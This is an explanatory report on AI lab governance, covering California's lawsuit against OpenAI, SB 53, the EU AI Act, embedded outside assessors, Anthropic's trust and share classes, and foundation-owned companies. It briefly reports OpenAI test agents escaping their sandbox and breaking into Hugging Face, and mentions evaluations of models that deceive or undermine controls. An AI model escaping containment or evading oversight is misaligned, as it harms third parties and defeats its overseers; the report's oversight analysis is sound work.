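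Not For Private Gain says the incident calls into question whether the PBC's directors considered only the mission on safety and security issues, as their charter requires. But whether they broke that rule depends on what they considered, and there is no public evidence that they considered these tests at all. The incident is better evidence that the nonprofit's supervision did not reach the daily decisions of technical staff. Similar accidents at Anthropic and Meta suggest that OpenAI's legal structure did not cause the problem, although it was supposed to make OpenAI more careful than an ordinary company.

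OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the company's investigation, which gives the committee a reason to demand internal records. But the investigation should also cover why the committee did not step in earlier, so an outside enforcer has good reason to investigate too.

### California's lawsuit

In October 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the concessions he had secured would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). Thirteen months later, he wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

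By then he had sued both the Foundation and the PBC. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, 2026, alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

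No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta based the case on two laws that apply to any business. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers dangers to a whole community. He could bring much the same case against Meta, which has never promised to put its mission first. These laws probably suit the facts better than the restructuring agreements do, because Bonta can show deception by comparing OpenAI's public assurances with what its staff did, while showing a breach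 of the mission-only rule would require evidence of what directors had considered. He may still use his powers over charities later, since the memorandum reserves all his rights.

Bonta is seeking a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, too little to affect a company of OpenAI's size. California courts have sometimes counted each deceived customer as a separate violation, and a million customers would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion per defendant. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of money meant for charity, so a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would serve the public better than a fine. Bonta has asked for such an order too. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, according to Boone.

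The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas (legal demands for information) with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the further charge that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation. If the charges are true, the regular meetings promised in the memorandum did not give the attorney general the information he needed in a crisis. A lawsuit lets him ask a judge to order disclosure.

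Officials with no role in the restructuring have also acted. In August 2026, a group of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer protection law, demanded documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. With so many investigators, it is less likely that all of them will lose interest. But these officials were not parties to the 2025 conditions and have no special duty to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose.

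### How a statute can make a safety framework binding

Consumer law can punish a company for misleading the public about its safety policy. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can bring the case. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the accusation, and the group had no right to sue over it.

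A developer cannot escape SB 53 by choosing a different legal form, which is a major advantage over the charters and agreements described so far. xAI dropped its benefit corporation status, for example, but its duties under the law did not change. The law also addresses part of the competition problem, because every large developer has to follow its own framework.

The penalty is small, however. The developer in the earlier example, which could save $4 billion by releasing a faulty model, would have to be fined the maximum for more than 4,000 violations before the incentive disappeared. The law works mainly through publicity and the fear of further lawsuits. If a company is found to have broken its own safety rules, it could lose customers, and the victims of an accident could find it easier to sue.

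SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The Hugging Face incident did not qualify. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Even when an incident qualifies, the developer reports it to the state, not to the public. It is reasonable to let developers provoke dangerous behaviour in a sealed test without filing a report each time, but the exclusion makes little sense once a test has affected another company.

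Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but that the work is not finished. The governor had vetoed his earlier, tougher bill, and Wiener softened the second one to get it signed. *OpenAI Report Card* acknowledges that OpenAI asked the governor after the incident to strengthen the law, including with independent audits.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. Developers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, which requires them to write and carry out a safety framework. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide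 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation.

Under SB 53, much of a company's duty depends on what it has written in its framework, whereas the AI Act requires it to reduce serious risks whatever its framework says. A company therefore gains less by writing a weak framework under the AI Act. But European officials have a harder job, because they must judge whether a company's measures are good enough, and the company will often know far more about its models than they do.

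### Does the law reward weaker promises?

If a law punishes companies for breaking their own rules, a cautious lawyer will advise them to write fewer rules. Two OpenAI documents offer a way to examine this worry. The Preparedness Framework is the company's voluntary safety framework. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with SB 53 and the European code. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found that several promises in the Preparedness Framework are missing or weaker in the Frontier Governance Framework.

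| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models that reach a critical level of danger | OpenAI stops further development | No such promise |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges risks and safeguards | An internal safety advisory group | No such role for the group |
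| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The missing promises are among the most burdensome to keep. A duty to stop development could delay OpenAI's main product, while OpenAI could hardly break a statement that it "may" ask for advice. The difference over internal models matters particularly after July 2026, because the harm came from models being tested inside the company. These differences are what one would expect if OpenAI had tried to limit its legal duties.

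The laws did not necessarily make OpenAI less safe. The Preparedness Framework remained in effect, and in August OpenAI paused some work on its model Astra because it judged that the model might have reached the critical level for hacking. The public kept every earlier voluntary promise, and some weaker promises had become enforceable. Many companies keep a narrow document for regulators and a more ambitious internal policy. A single case also cannot show how OpenAI would have written its policies without these laws.

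The greater danger is that a company will take only the legal document seriously and neglect the other. There are some signs of this at OpenAI, which had promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year. In September 2026 the version in use was 17 months old and did not mention that the company had split into a nonprofit and a PBC. The framework was also supposed to set out safeguards for critical models before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. OpenAI announced in August that it would update the framework, after the incident had shown that this was needed.

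Bonta's lawsuit may reduce the advantage of keeping the strongest promises out of OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring them of safeguards while failing to follow its own internal policies. If the court accepts this argument, a promise left out of the framework could still have legal consequences when OpenAI repeats it to customers. That would discourage empty promises, but it would also give developers a reason to say less about safety in public. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring every framework to contain minimum commitments, such as independent testing or rules for models in internal use, so that companies can't escape these obligations by saying nothing.

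### Outside assessors

All these enforcers depend on information that OpenAI holds. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on the day California sued, announced that staff from four organisations would examine the company's work from inside. Apollo Research, like METR, tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, Transluce builds tools for understanding them, and Goodfire studies their internal workings.

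Outside testers previously saw much less. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. Testers also usually received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and argues that assessors need the same access as employees.

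The new arrangements give them part of that. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

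Under its terms with Apollo, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Such a disclosure would be especially useful to an attorney general, who could use it to decide what evidence to subpoena, since a confidentiality agreement does not normally override a subpoena.

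*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but concludes that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire reportedly turned down an acquisition by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, however, which shows at least some independence.

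OpenAI started the programme voluntarily and agreed the length and scope of each assessment, so it could decline to renew one that proved embarrassing. An assessor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. The assessors also cannot stop a training run or a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work "may not amount to much" if its findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

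The Foundation's agreement with the PBC entitles it to the access and resources it reasonably needs, so it could appoint its own assessors, decide what they examine and have them report to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee, which could halt a release based on their findings, would then have technical staff who did not depend on OpenAI's managers for their next contract.

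## Control by a trust: Anthropic's board before and after its stock-market listing

Anthropic's main outside control is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of up to five trustees who can elect four of the company's seven directors. No charity controls Anthropic, and it has no agreement with an attorney general. The trust dates from 2023 but gained the right to elect a majority of the board only in February 2026. Nine months later, the stock-market listing gave Anthropic's founders a majority of the votes on most other matters.

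### How the trust works

The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so its trustees serve a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Anthropic told investors that the trust should help ensure that management "responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation". The trustees therefore look for much the same balance as the directors, but unlike most of the directors and staff, they have no financial stake in the result. For example, they would not profit from a release that added $100 billion to Anthropic's value, while the founders would become much richer.

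Anthropic picked the first five trustees. Since then the trustees have chosen their colleagues by majority vote, for one-year terms with no limit on renewals. They must tell the nominating committee of Anthropic's board before they appoint anyone, according to Zinner. The committee cannot veto a candidate, but the notice gives it time to argue against one. The short terms make each trustee depend on the others, since a majority could let a dissenting colleague's term run out.

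The trust acts through one Class T share, which pays nothing and carries the right to elect and remove the four directors. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, under Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could not order the company to hold it back. They would have to persuade the directors they had elected, and replace some of them if that failed.

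The trustees also have to learn of a danger in time. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify them before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. The trust's four directors can do that by voting together, but this is slower and less certain than a veto held by the trustees themselves.

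### The slow rise to a majority

When Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, it planned to let the trust elect more directors as time passed and the company raised money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. The trust elected its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and another, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, a year later. In February 2026 it gained the right to fill four of the seven seats. Directors elected by the trust first held all four on April 14, when Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

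That majority lasted 38 days. Kreps resigned on May 22, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and the trust had still not replaced him in early October. This left three directors appointed by the trust and three elected by stockholders. Anthropic had not announced who appointed one of the trust's three, the former Trump White House official Chris Liddell, but loops concluded by elimination that the trust must have. If the board split evenly, the pre-listing charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For at least four months, he could therefore win most board votes with the support of only the other two stockholder-elected directors.

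Anthropic met its four-year deadline more than a year early. A careful search for a director may also justify a few months' delay, especially just before a listing. But the vacancy shows that a right to elect a majority gives no protection until the trustees use it. In February 2026, when the board dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause, the trust had elected at most half of the directors.

Earlier versions of the charter would have limited the trust's power even after it had chosen a majority of the directors. On certain matters, listed in a secret agreement, Anthropic needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by its preferred investors. The original plan gave the trust three of five board seats, or 60%, so its directors would have been one vote short of the threshold, and the investors' director could have approved what they opposed. Anthropic had removed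 this rule from the charter by October 2026.

### The five classes of shares

Since the listing, Anthropic has had five classes of common stock. Two carry a claim on the company's profits, and the other three only assign votes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
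| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's public benefit fund | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Stockholders make nearly all their decisions by the general vote, including electing the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Before the listing, holders of ordinary common shares elected two of these, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares elected the third, Yasmin Razavi. The founders' share now carries a majority of the vote for all three seats. The listing therefore moved power over one seat from investors to founders and did not change the trust's seats.

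The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company had asked its stockholders to approve the founders' share of the votes. Palantir, a data-analysis company, gave its three founders similar voting control when it listed in 2020. Anthropic's co-founders decide together how to cast their 50.1%, so four of the seven can direct it. If no majority agrees, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so if 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of the founders' votes do too. Issuing new stock does not reduce the 50.1%.

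Lichtenberg reported that the co-founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Because Class N makes up about a third of all the stock, those shares together carry about 7% of the general vote, giving the founders roughly 57% if they vote alike. Giving away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, would reduce that to about 51.5%.

Such control is common in the industry. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. These figures should reassure investors more than the public, because they measure only returns. Unequal votes may also not be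 the cause of the higher returns, since the most promising companies may be the ones whose founders can insist on keeping control.

### Suppliers without votes

Class N shares give Anthropic's largest commercial partners no vote in its board elections. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of these shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the chip maker Broadcom. Five of the seven already sold chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners.

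These companies also have influence through their contracts, which set when Anthropic can draw on financing, which deliveries trigger a payment and what happens if it falls behind on rent. A supplier that can withhold computing power has some leverage even if it owns no shares, as OpenAI's nonprofit board learned from its dependence on Microsoft in 2023. Zinner stresses that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

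The listing also reduced this dependence for a time. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale, more than enough to cover the roughly $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the 12 months after September. But its longer-term commitments total roughly $900 billion.

### Who would win a disputed vote

If the founders wanted to release a model and the trust's directors wanted to wait, the trust's directors would win by four votes to three, provided all seven seats were filled and each side voted together. They could also dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. The founders could not use their 50.1% to remove those four directors, because that power belongs to the holder of the Class T share. OpenAI's board had similar authority over its chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's directors would face the same risk that most of the staff would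 side with the chief executive.

If one director from the trust agrees with the founders, the release goes ahead by the same four votes to three. Directors must use their own judgement, so the trustees cannot tell them how to vote. The trustees can only replace them, probably after the decision. Filling one of the trust's four seats also requires additional approval. If that approval has to come from outside the trust, the trustees can freely fill only three of the seven seats, which is not a majority.

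The founders can defeat a stockholder proposal even if most Class A votes support it. Suppose public investors propose that Anthropic restore its commitment to pause, and 80% of Class A votes support them. The proposal would have 39.9% of the general vote, so it would pass only if the founders supported it or could not agree among themselves. Anthropic warned in its filing that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". Even if a proposal passed, it would usually be advisory, and the board could ignore it.

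Delaware law normally requires the board to propose a charter amendment and a majority of the stockholders' votes to approve it. The trust's directors can block an amendment at the board if all four oppose it, and the founders can block it in the stockholder vote. To end Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, the founders would therefore need the support of one of the trust's directors, plus any further approval the charter requires. The trust's directors would need the founders' support to add a safety limit to the charter. An amendment that weakened the Class T share would normally also need the trust's consent, because Delaware law gives a class of stock a separate vote on changes that harm its rights.

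The trust and the founders can therefore each stop the other from rewriting the company's purpose. This is a real structural commitment, but it is much better at preserving the existing mission than at making it stricter.

### Overruling the trust

Anthropic saw the trust as an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes. In 2023 it described a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. It planned to raise the required majority as the trust gained seats.

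Contributors to AI safety forums have argued since 2024 about whether this made the trust powerless. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority and that Amazon and Google held large stakes. In one scenario, an activist investor buys enough shares to reach the supermajority, replaces management with people who care only about profit, and sells after the price rises. The bidder in Hart and Zingales's pollution example makes money in much the same way.

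Others replied that someone should be able to check the trustees, since they choose their own successors. One suggestion was to give each stockholder votes equal to the square root of their percentage holding, so that overruling the trust would take many independent people. If Amazon held 14.6% and a thousand employees held 0.01% each, Amazon would outvote the employees 14.6 to 10 when votes were proportional to holdings. Under the square-root rule, the employees would have 100 votes and Amazon 3.8. But Amazon could multiply its votes by ten by splitting its holding equally among a hundred subsidiaries, so the rule would need to treat related owners as one.

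Fried and Reiter, the Harvard scholars who criticised self-appointed guardians, see the failsafe as an advantage. According to Fortune (2026), their paper ranks Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors can end the trust. If those in charge of the trust adopted a mistaken view of the mission, investors could remove them before the trustees ruined the company. People who fear investors see this power as a weakness.

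The listing changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's registration statement that the founders can do so if the employees join them. An activist investor could now buy every publicly traded Anthropic share and still have less than half of the general vote. The critics therefore have much less reason to fear Amazon and Google, but insiders can now defeat the trust more easily than outsiders can.

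This weakens the trust most in a conflict with the founders. Employees would be choosing between trustees most had never met and founders they had chosen to work for. Many also own shares that would rise in value after a profitable release. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with Altman, enough to meet almost any threshold a charter could set.

Employees could also protect the trust. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because they worry about AI, and some might refuse to help founders who had plainly abandoned safety. The founders would have to make their case openly to people who know the technology well. Requiring employees' consent is much better than giving the founders a veto, though the size of the advantage depends on how divided the staff are when they vote.

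### When the founders leave

The founders' special share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in their joint company for 90 days. Until then it keeps its full weight, so if only three were left, two of them could direct 50.1% of the general vote. Five founders would have to leave before outside stockholders gained any control.

After that, Class A holders would decide the general vote, and Anthropic's board would divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, compares this arrangement to US Senate elections and notes that companies once widely used it to discourage hostile takeovers. Someone who bought most of the Class A shares could win the three seats outside the trust's control, but this might take three annual elections. The trust would still elect the other four.

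The trust would then be at its strongest, because no group of founders would remain to lead a campaign against it. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic at that point. But the activist scenario could return if ordinary stockholders could then overrule the trust, since an activist could buy their voting shares on the stock market.

Anthropic has also prepared for the loss of the Class T share. If someone with no commitment to the mission obtained it, directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". This protection is modest because the duty to balance leaves directors so much freedom. Anthropic told investors that it wanted "to preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

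### The trustees and their critics

Anthropic could answer the objection about secrecy more easily than any other. In early October 2026 it had published neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement that the trust appears to have joined. According to loops, the voting agreement might oblige the trust to appoint directors in particular ways. Anthropic's filing has since described the main rights of each class of stock. That description carries some weight because investors can sue a company whose prospectus misleads them, but a summary for investors is a poor substitute for the agreement itself, where a single exception can matter more than the general rule.

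Critics also object that trustees choose new trustees, but every alternative has a drawback. Founders would choose people who agreed with them, investors would choose people who favoured profit, and a government could use its appointments to control a company that has already fought with the Pentagon. Anthropic could reduce the problem by letting an independent body, such as a scientific academy, nominate one or two of the five trustees.

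The trustees also depend on Anthropic for most of what they know. None of them works there, and a model's danger may be clear only to a few engineers. The directors they elect can find out more, because Delaware law lets directors inspect a company's records for purposes connected with their duties, but they still have to know what to ask for. OpenAI's safety committee also had formal authority, and it did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

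Anthropic describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four who served at the time of the filing were:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a think tank on national security
- Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security

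The fifth seat was vacant. None of the four trustees made their name in AI safety research. The original group included a well-known safety researcher, Paul Christiano, who left for a government post in 2024 and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board two years later. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

The trustees' main task is to choose directors, and someone who has run a central bank or a large health charity may do that better than a machine-learning researcher. Trustees can also hire advisers. This is a good defence of choosing trustees without AI expertise, as long as the directors they choose understand the dangers. In October, the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consisted of Narasimhan, a drug company's chief executive, and Liddell, a former government official. Narasimhan knows how a regulated industry tests risky products,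 but neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher. If the trust chooses both trustees and directors for their general judgement, there may be no one in either group who can challenge the company's engineers on a technical point.

The founders' new powers are harder to defend as part of a system of checks. Anthropic called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and they may well be. They know the technology, they have refused some profitable work, and seven people are less likely than one to follow a single person's whim. But they also run the company. Daniela Amodei is its president, chairs its board and sits on its nominating committee, which is told in advance about new trustees. Nasdaq's rules would normally require independent directors on that committee. Amodei can sit on it because the trust's right to elect most of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company",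 which is exempt from that requirement.

Investors have less reason than usual to complain, because they knew how the company was controlled when they bought the shares. Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, discussed the filing with the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita as an experiment in corporate governance. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the structure. Public stockholders have almost no way to apply that pressure by voting, so it is more likely to come through the staff, who can now see every day what their shares are worth, and through the company's need to sell more stock at a good price.

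### What the trust has done so far

The trust's visible work consists of appointments. The directors it chose include the lead independent director, Hastings, and both members of the safety and risk committee. Bernanke joined the trustees in June 2026 and Stubbs in October. These are experienced people with reputations to lose, so Anthropic would probably find them harder to ignore than less well-known people. But the trust also left a board seat empty for months in the year when Anthropic was redesigning how it is controlled.

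Anthropic consults the trust before the board approves changes to the company's safety policy, and it did so before the change in February 2026. Little is public about what the trustees advised on that change, whether they objected to losing the commitment to pause, or whether management altered anything in response. The trust's advice is not binding, so even if the trustees had objected unanimously, the decision would have remained with the board, where the trust did not yet have a majority.

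No public record shows the trust removing a director, or its directors outvoting the founders. This could mean that the trustees and founders agreed on every important question, that the founders dropped plans they expected the trust's directors to reject, or that the trustees approved whatever management proposed. Anthropic could help outsiders tell these apart, without revealing trade secrets, by publishing each year how often the trustees met, which safety decisions they saw before the board voted, and how many times they asked for information and did not get it.

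## What foundation-owned companies and protected missions outside AI show

Anthropic's trust is three years old and OpenAI's present structure is one year old, so neither has much of a record. Some older businesses controlled by foundations have longer records. The Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the Danish brewer, dates from 1876. PhiLab's *Danish Industrial Foundations* describes how foundations also control the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the shipping group Maersk.

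### How a foundation controls Novo Nordisk

In foundation ownership, a foundation with no owners of its own controls a business as the foundation's charter requires. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022) call these bodies enterprise foundations, and other researchers call them industrial foundations. A founder who gives a company to one cannot take it back. The foundation may earn profits but can give them only to charity, according to *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023).

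The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls 77.3% of the votes in Novo Nordisk with 28.1% of the capital. It holds its shares through Novo Holdings, a company it wholly owns. Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* describes two classes of stock. The A shares make up 24.1% of the capital, and Novo Holdings owns all of them. Each has ten times the votes of a B share, the class that trades in Copenhagen and New York. Novo Holdings also owns B shares equal to 4% of the capital. For every 100 shares in the company, it therefore has 24.1 × 10 + 4 = 245 votes out of about 317, or 77.3%, which matches the figure it publishes.

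A listed company can raise a great deal of money under this arrangement while the foundation keeps control. Novo Nordisk could sell 173 new B shares for every 100 shares that exist today before the foundation lost its voting majority. By then, the foundation would own only about 10% of the capital.

Novo Nordisk pays dividends according to each stockholder's share of the capital, not of the votes, so 28 of every 100 kroner go to Novo Holdings and 72 to other stockholders. Novo Holdings (2026) reported receiving 15 billion kroner (about €2 billion) in dividends from the companies in the group in 2025. It reinvests part of its income and passes the rest to the foundation, which spends it on grants, mainly for science and health.

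The foundation's directors can't sell control, because its articles forbid the sale of the A shares and oblige it to keep a controlling interest in Novo Nordisk and in a second listed company, Novonesis (Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Apply for grants*). The Danish Business Authority, a state agency, supervises enterprise foundations and can remove their directors for serious misconduct. Their boards also need official permission to change the charter. By comparison, the OpenAI Foundation's board only needs to give notice before it gives up its special shares.

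In November 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation showed how quickly it could change the company's board. Novo Nordisk's weight-loss drug Wegovy was losing ground to a rival, and the foundation wanted a different board. According to Particle News' *Novo Nordisk Foundation installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair after shareholder vote*, the foundation's chair also became the company's chair at a single shareholder meeting. The manager of Norway's oil fund abstained and a large Californian pension fund voted against, but the foundation had 77% of the votes and didn't need their support. The foundation used its power to rescue sales, but nobody has seen it use that power to give up a large profit for the public's sake.

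Such a foundation also depends heavily on one company, a risk the OpenAI Foundation shares. Novo Holdings' assets fell by 34% in 2025, mostly because Novo Nordisk's share price dropped (BioSpace's *Novo Holdings assets fell 34% in 2025 as its namesake drugmaker struggled*).

### What the research has found

Most of the evidence comes from Denmark, where foundation ownership is common, and from Steen Thomsen and his colleagues at Copenhagen Business School. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish foundation-owned companies with companies that had other kinds of owners. Foundations kept their companies longer than other owners did. Their companies also changed managers less often, carried less debt and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour that covers finance and investment.

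These results fit the idea that foundations are patient owners, but managers may also stay for years because nobody has a strong enough reason to dismiss bad ones. Thomsen's earlier comparisons of large Danish companies found that those owned by foundations were about as profitable as those owned by families or investors, which counts against the idea that foundations generally protect bad managers. The finding surprised economists, because a foundation's directors can't keep the profits and no bidder can take the company away from them.

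Supporters of foundation ownership often quote a more striking Danish figure, that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with 10% of other companies. This comparison is skewed because founders choose which companies to give away, and hardly anyone sets up a foundation to own a business that is about to fail.

Suppose that, of 100 new companies, 25 survive for 20 years and 10 survive for 40, whoever owns them. A company that has lasted 20 years then has a 40% chance of lasting 40. If founders transfer companies to foundations only at that age, 40% of foundation-owned companies will last 40 years even if the foundation contributes nothing. Researchers who ignored age would attribute the whole 30-point gap to foundation ownership. Matching companies by age, size and industry removes some of this error, but it can't remove differences that researchers don't observe,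 such as whether a founder ran the company with more concern for its future than most. An ideal comparison group would be companies whose founders seriously considered a foundation but, for an unrelated reason, sold the company or left it to their children. Such cases are rare.

Henry Hansmann of Yale Law School and Thomsen studied more than 100 Danish foundations and found that companies did better financially when there was more distance between the foundation's board and the company's managers, such as when different people sat on the two boards. Their explanation is that distance lets the foundation's directors judge the company as an owner would. By contrast, nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company board they are supposed to supervise. Hansmann and Thomsen measured profits, so their result doesn't show that distance protects a mission. But directors who can't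 judge their own company's finances objectively are unlikely to judge its safety any better.

Nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped to pay for the 2018 study. The article didn't mention this funding, but *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) added it a year later. The grant agreement guaranteed the researchers' independence, but much of what is known about these foundations comes from one research group that some of them have funded. A replication elsewhere would be more useful than another Danish paper.

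### Asset locks and veto shares

An asset lock is a legal rule that keeps an organisation's property dedicated to its purpose, even if the organisation is sold or closes. The United Kingdom built one into the community interest company (CIC), a form it introduced in 2005 for businesses that serve a community. A public regulator checks each company's purpose at registration and can later replace its directors.

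A CIC with stockholders may pay them no more than 35% of its distributable profits. It may transfer property only at full market value, unless the transfer goes to a charity or another CIC or otherwise benefits the community. If it closes, stockholders get back what the company originally received for their shares, and everything else goes to another body with an asset lock. Suppose investors paid £1 million for shares in a CIC that makes £10 million in a year. Together they can receive at most £3.5 million of it. If the company then sells its business for £100 million and closes without debts, they get back their £1 million and another asset-locked body gets the remaining £99 million.

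Unlike OpenAI's old profit cap, this limit applies from the first pound of profit, so the purpose benefits even if the company never becomes enormous. But the limit also makes the company's shares worth much less to investors. When Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, it sold about 7% of itself. If investors could expect only 35% of the profits, all its shares together might have been worth $338 billion, and it would have had to sell about 19% of itself to raise the same sum.

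An asset lock also protects the value of a company's property but doesn't control how people use it. A community interest company (CIC) that owned a dangerous AI model could lawfully sell it to a careless buyer for the full price. The lock would therefore suit a promise to share benefits much better than a promise about safety.

Steward ownership instead tries to protect control by giving the votes to people, called stewards, who have no claim on the profits and can't sell their votes for personal gain. The German engineering company Bosch has worked this way for decades. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of its shares but has no vote, while a separate body with hardly any financial stake holds about 93% of the votes. In 2022 the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia put all the voting stock, 2% of the total, into a trust and gave the other 98% to a nonprofit that fights climate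 change. Anthropic's founders resemble stewards in that their joint share pays nothing, but they also own billions of dollars' worth of ordinary stock, so they profit personally from the decisions they control.

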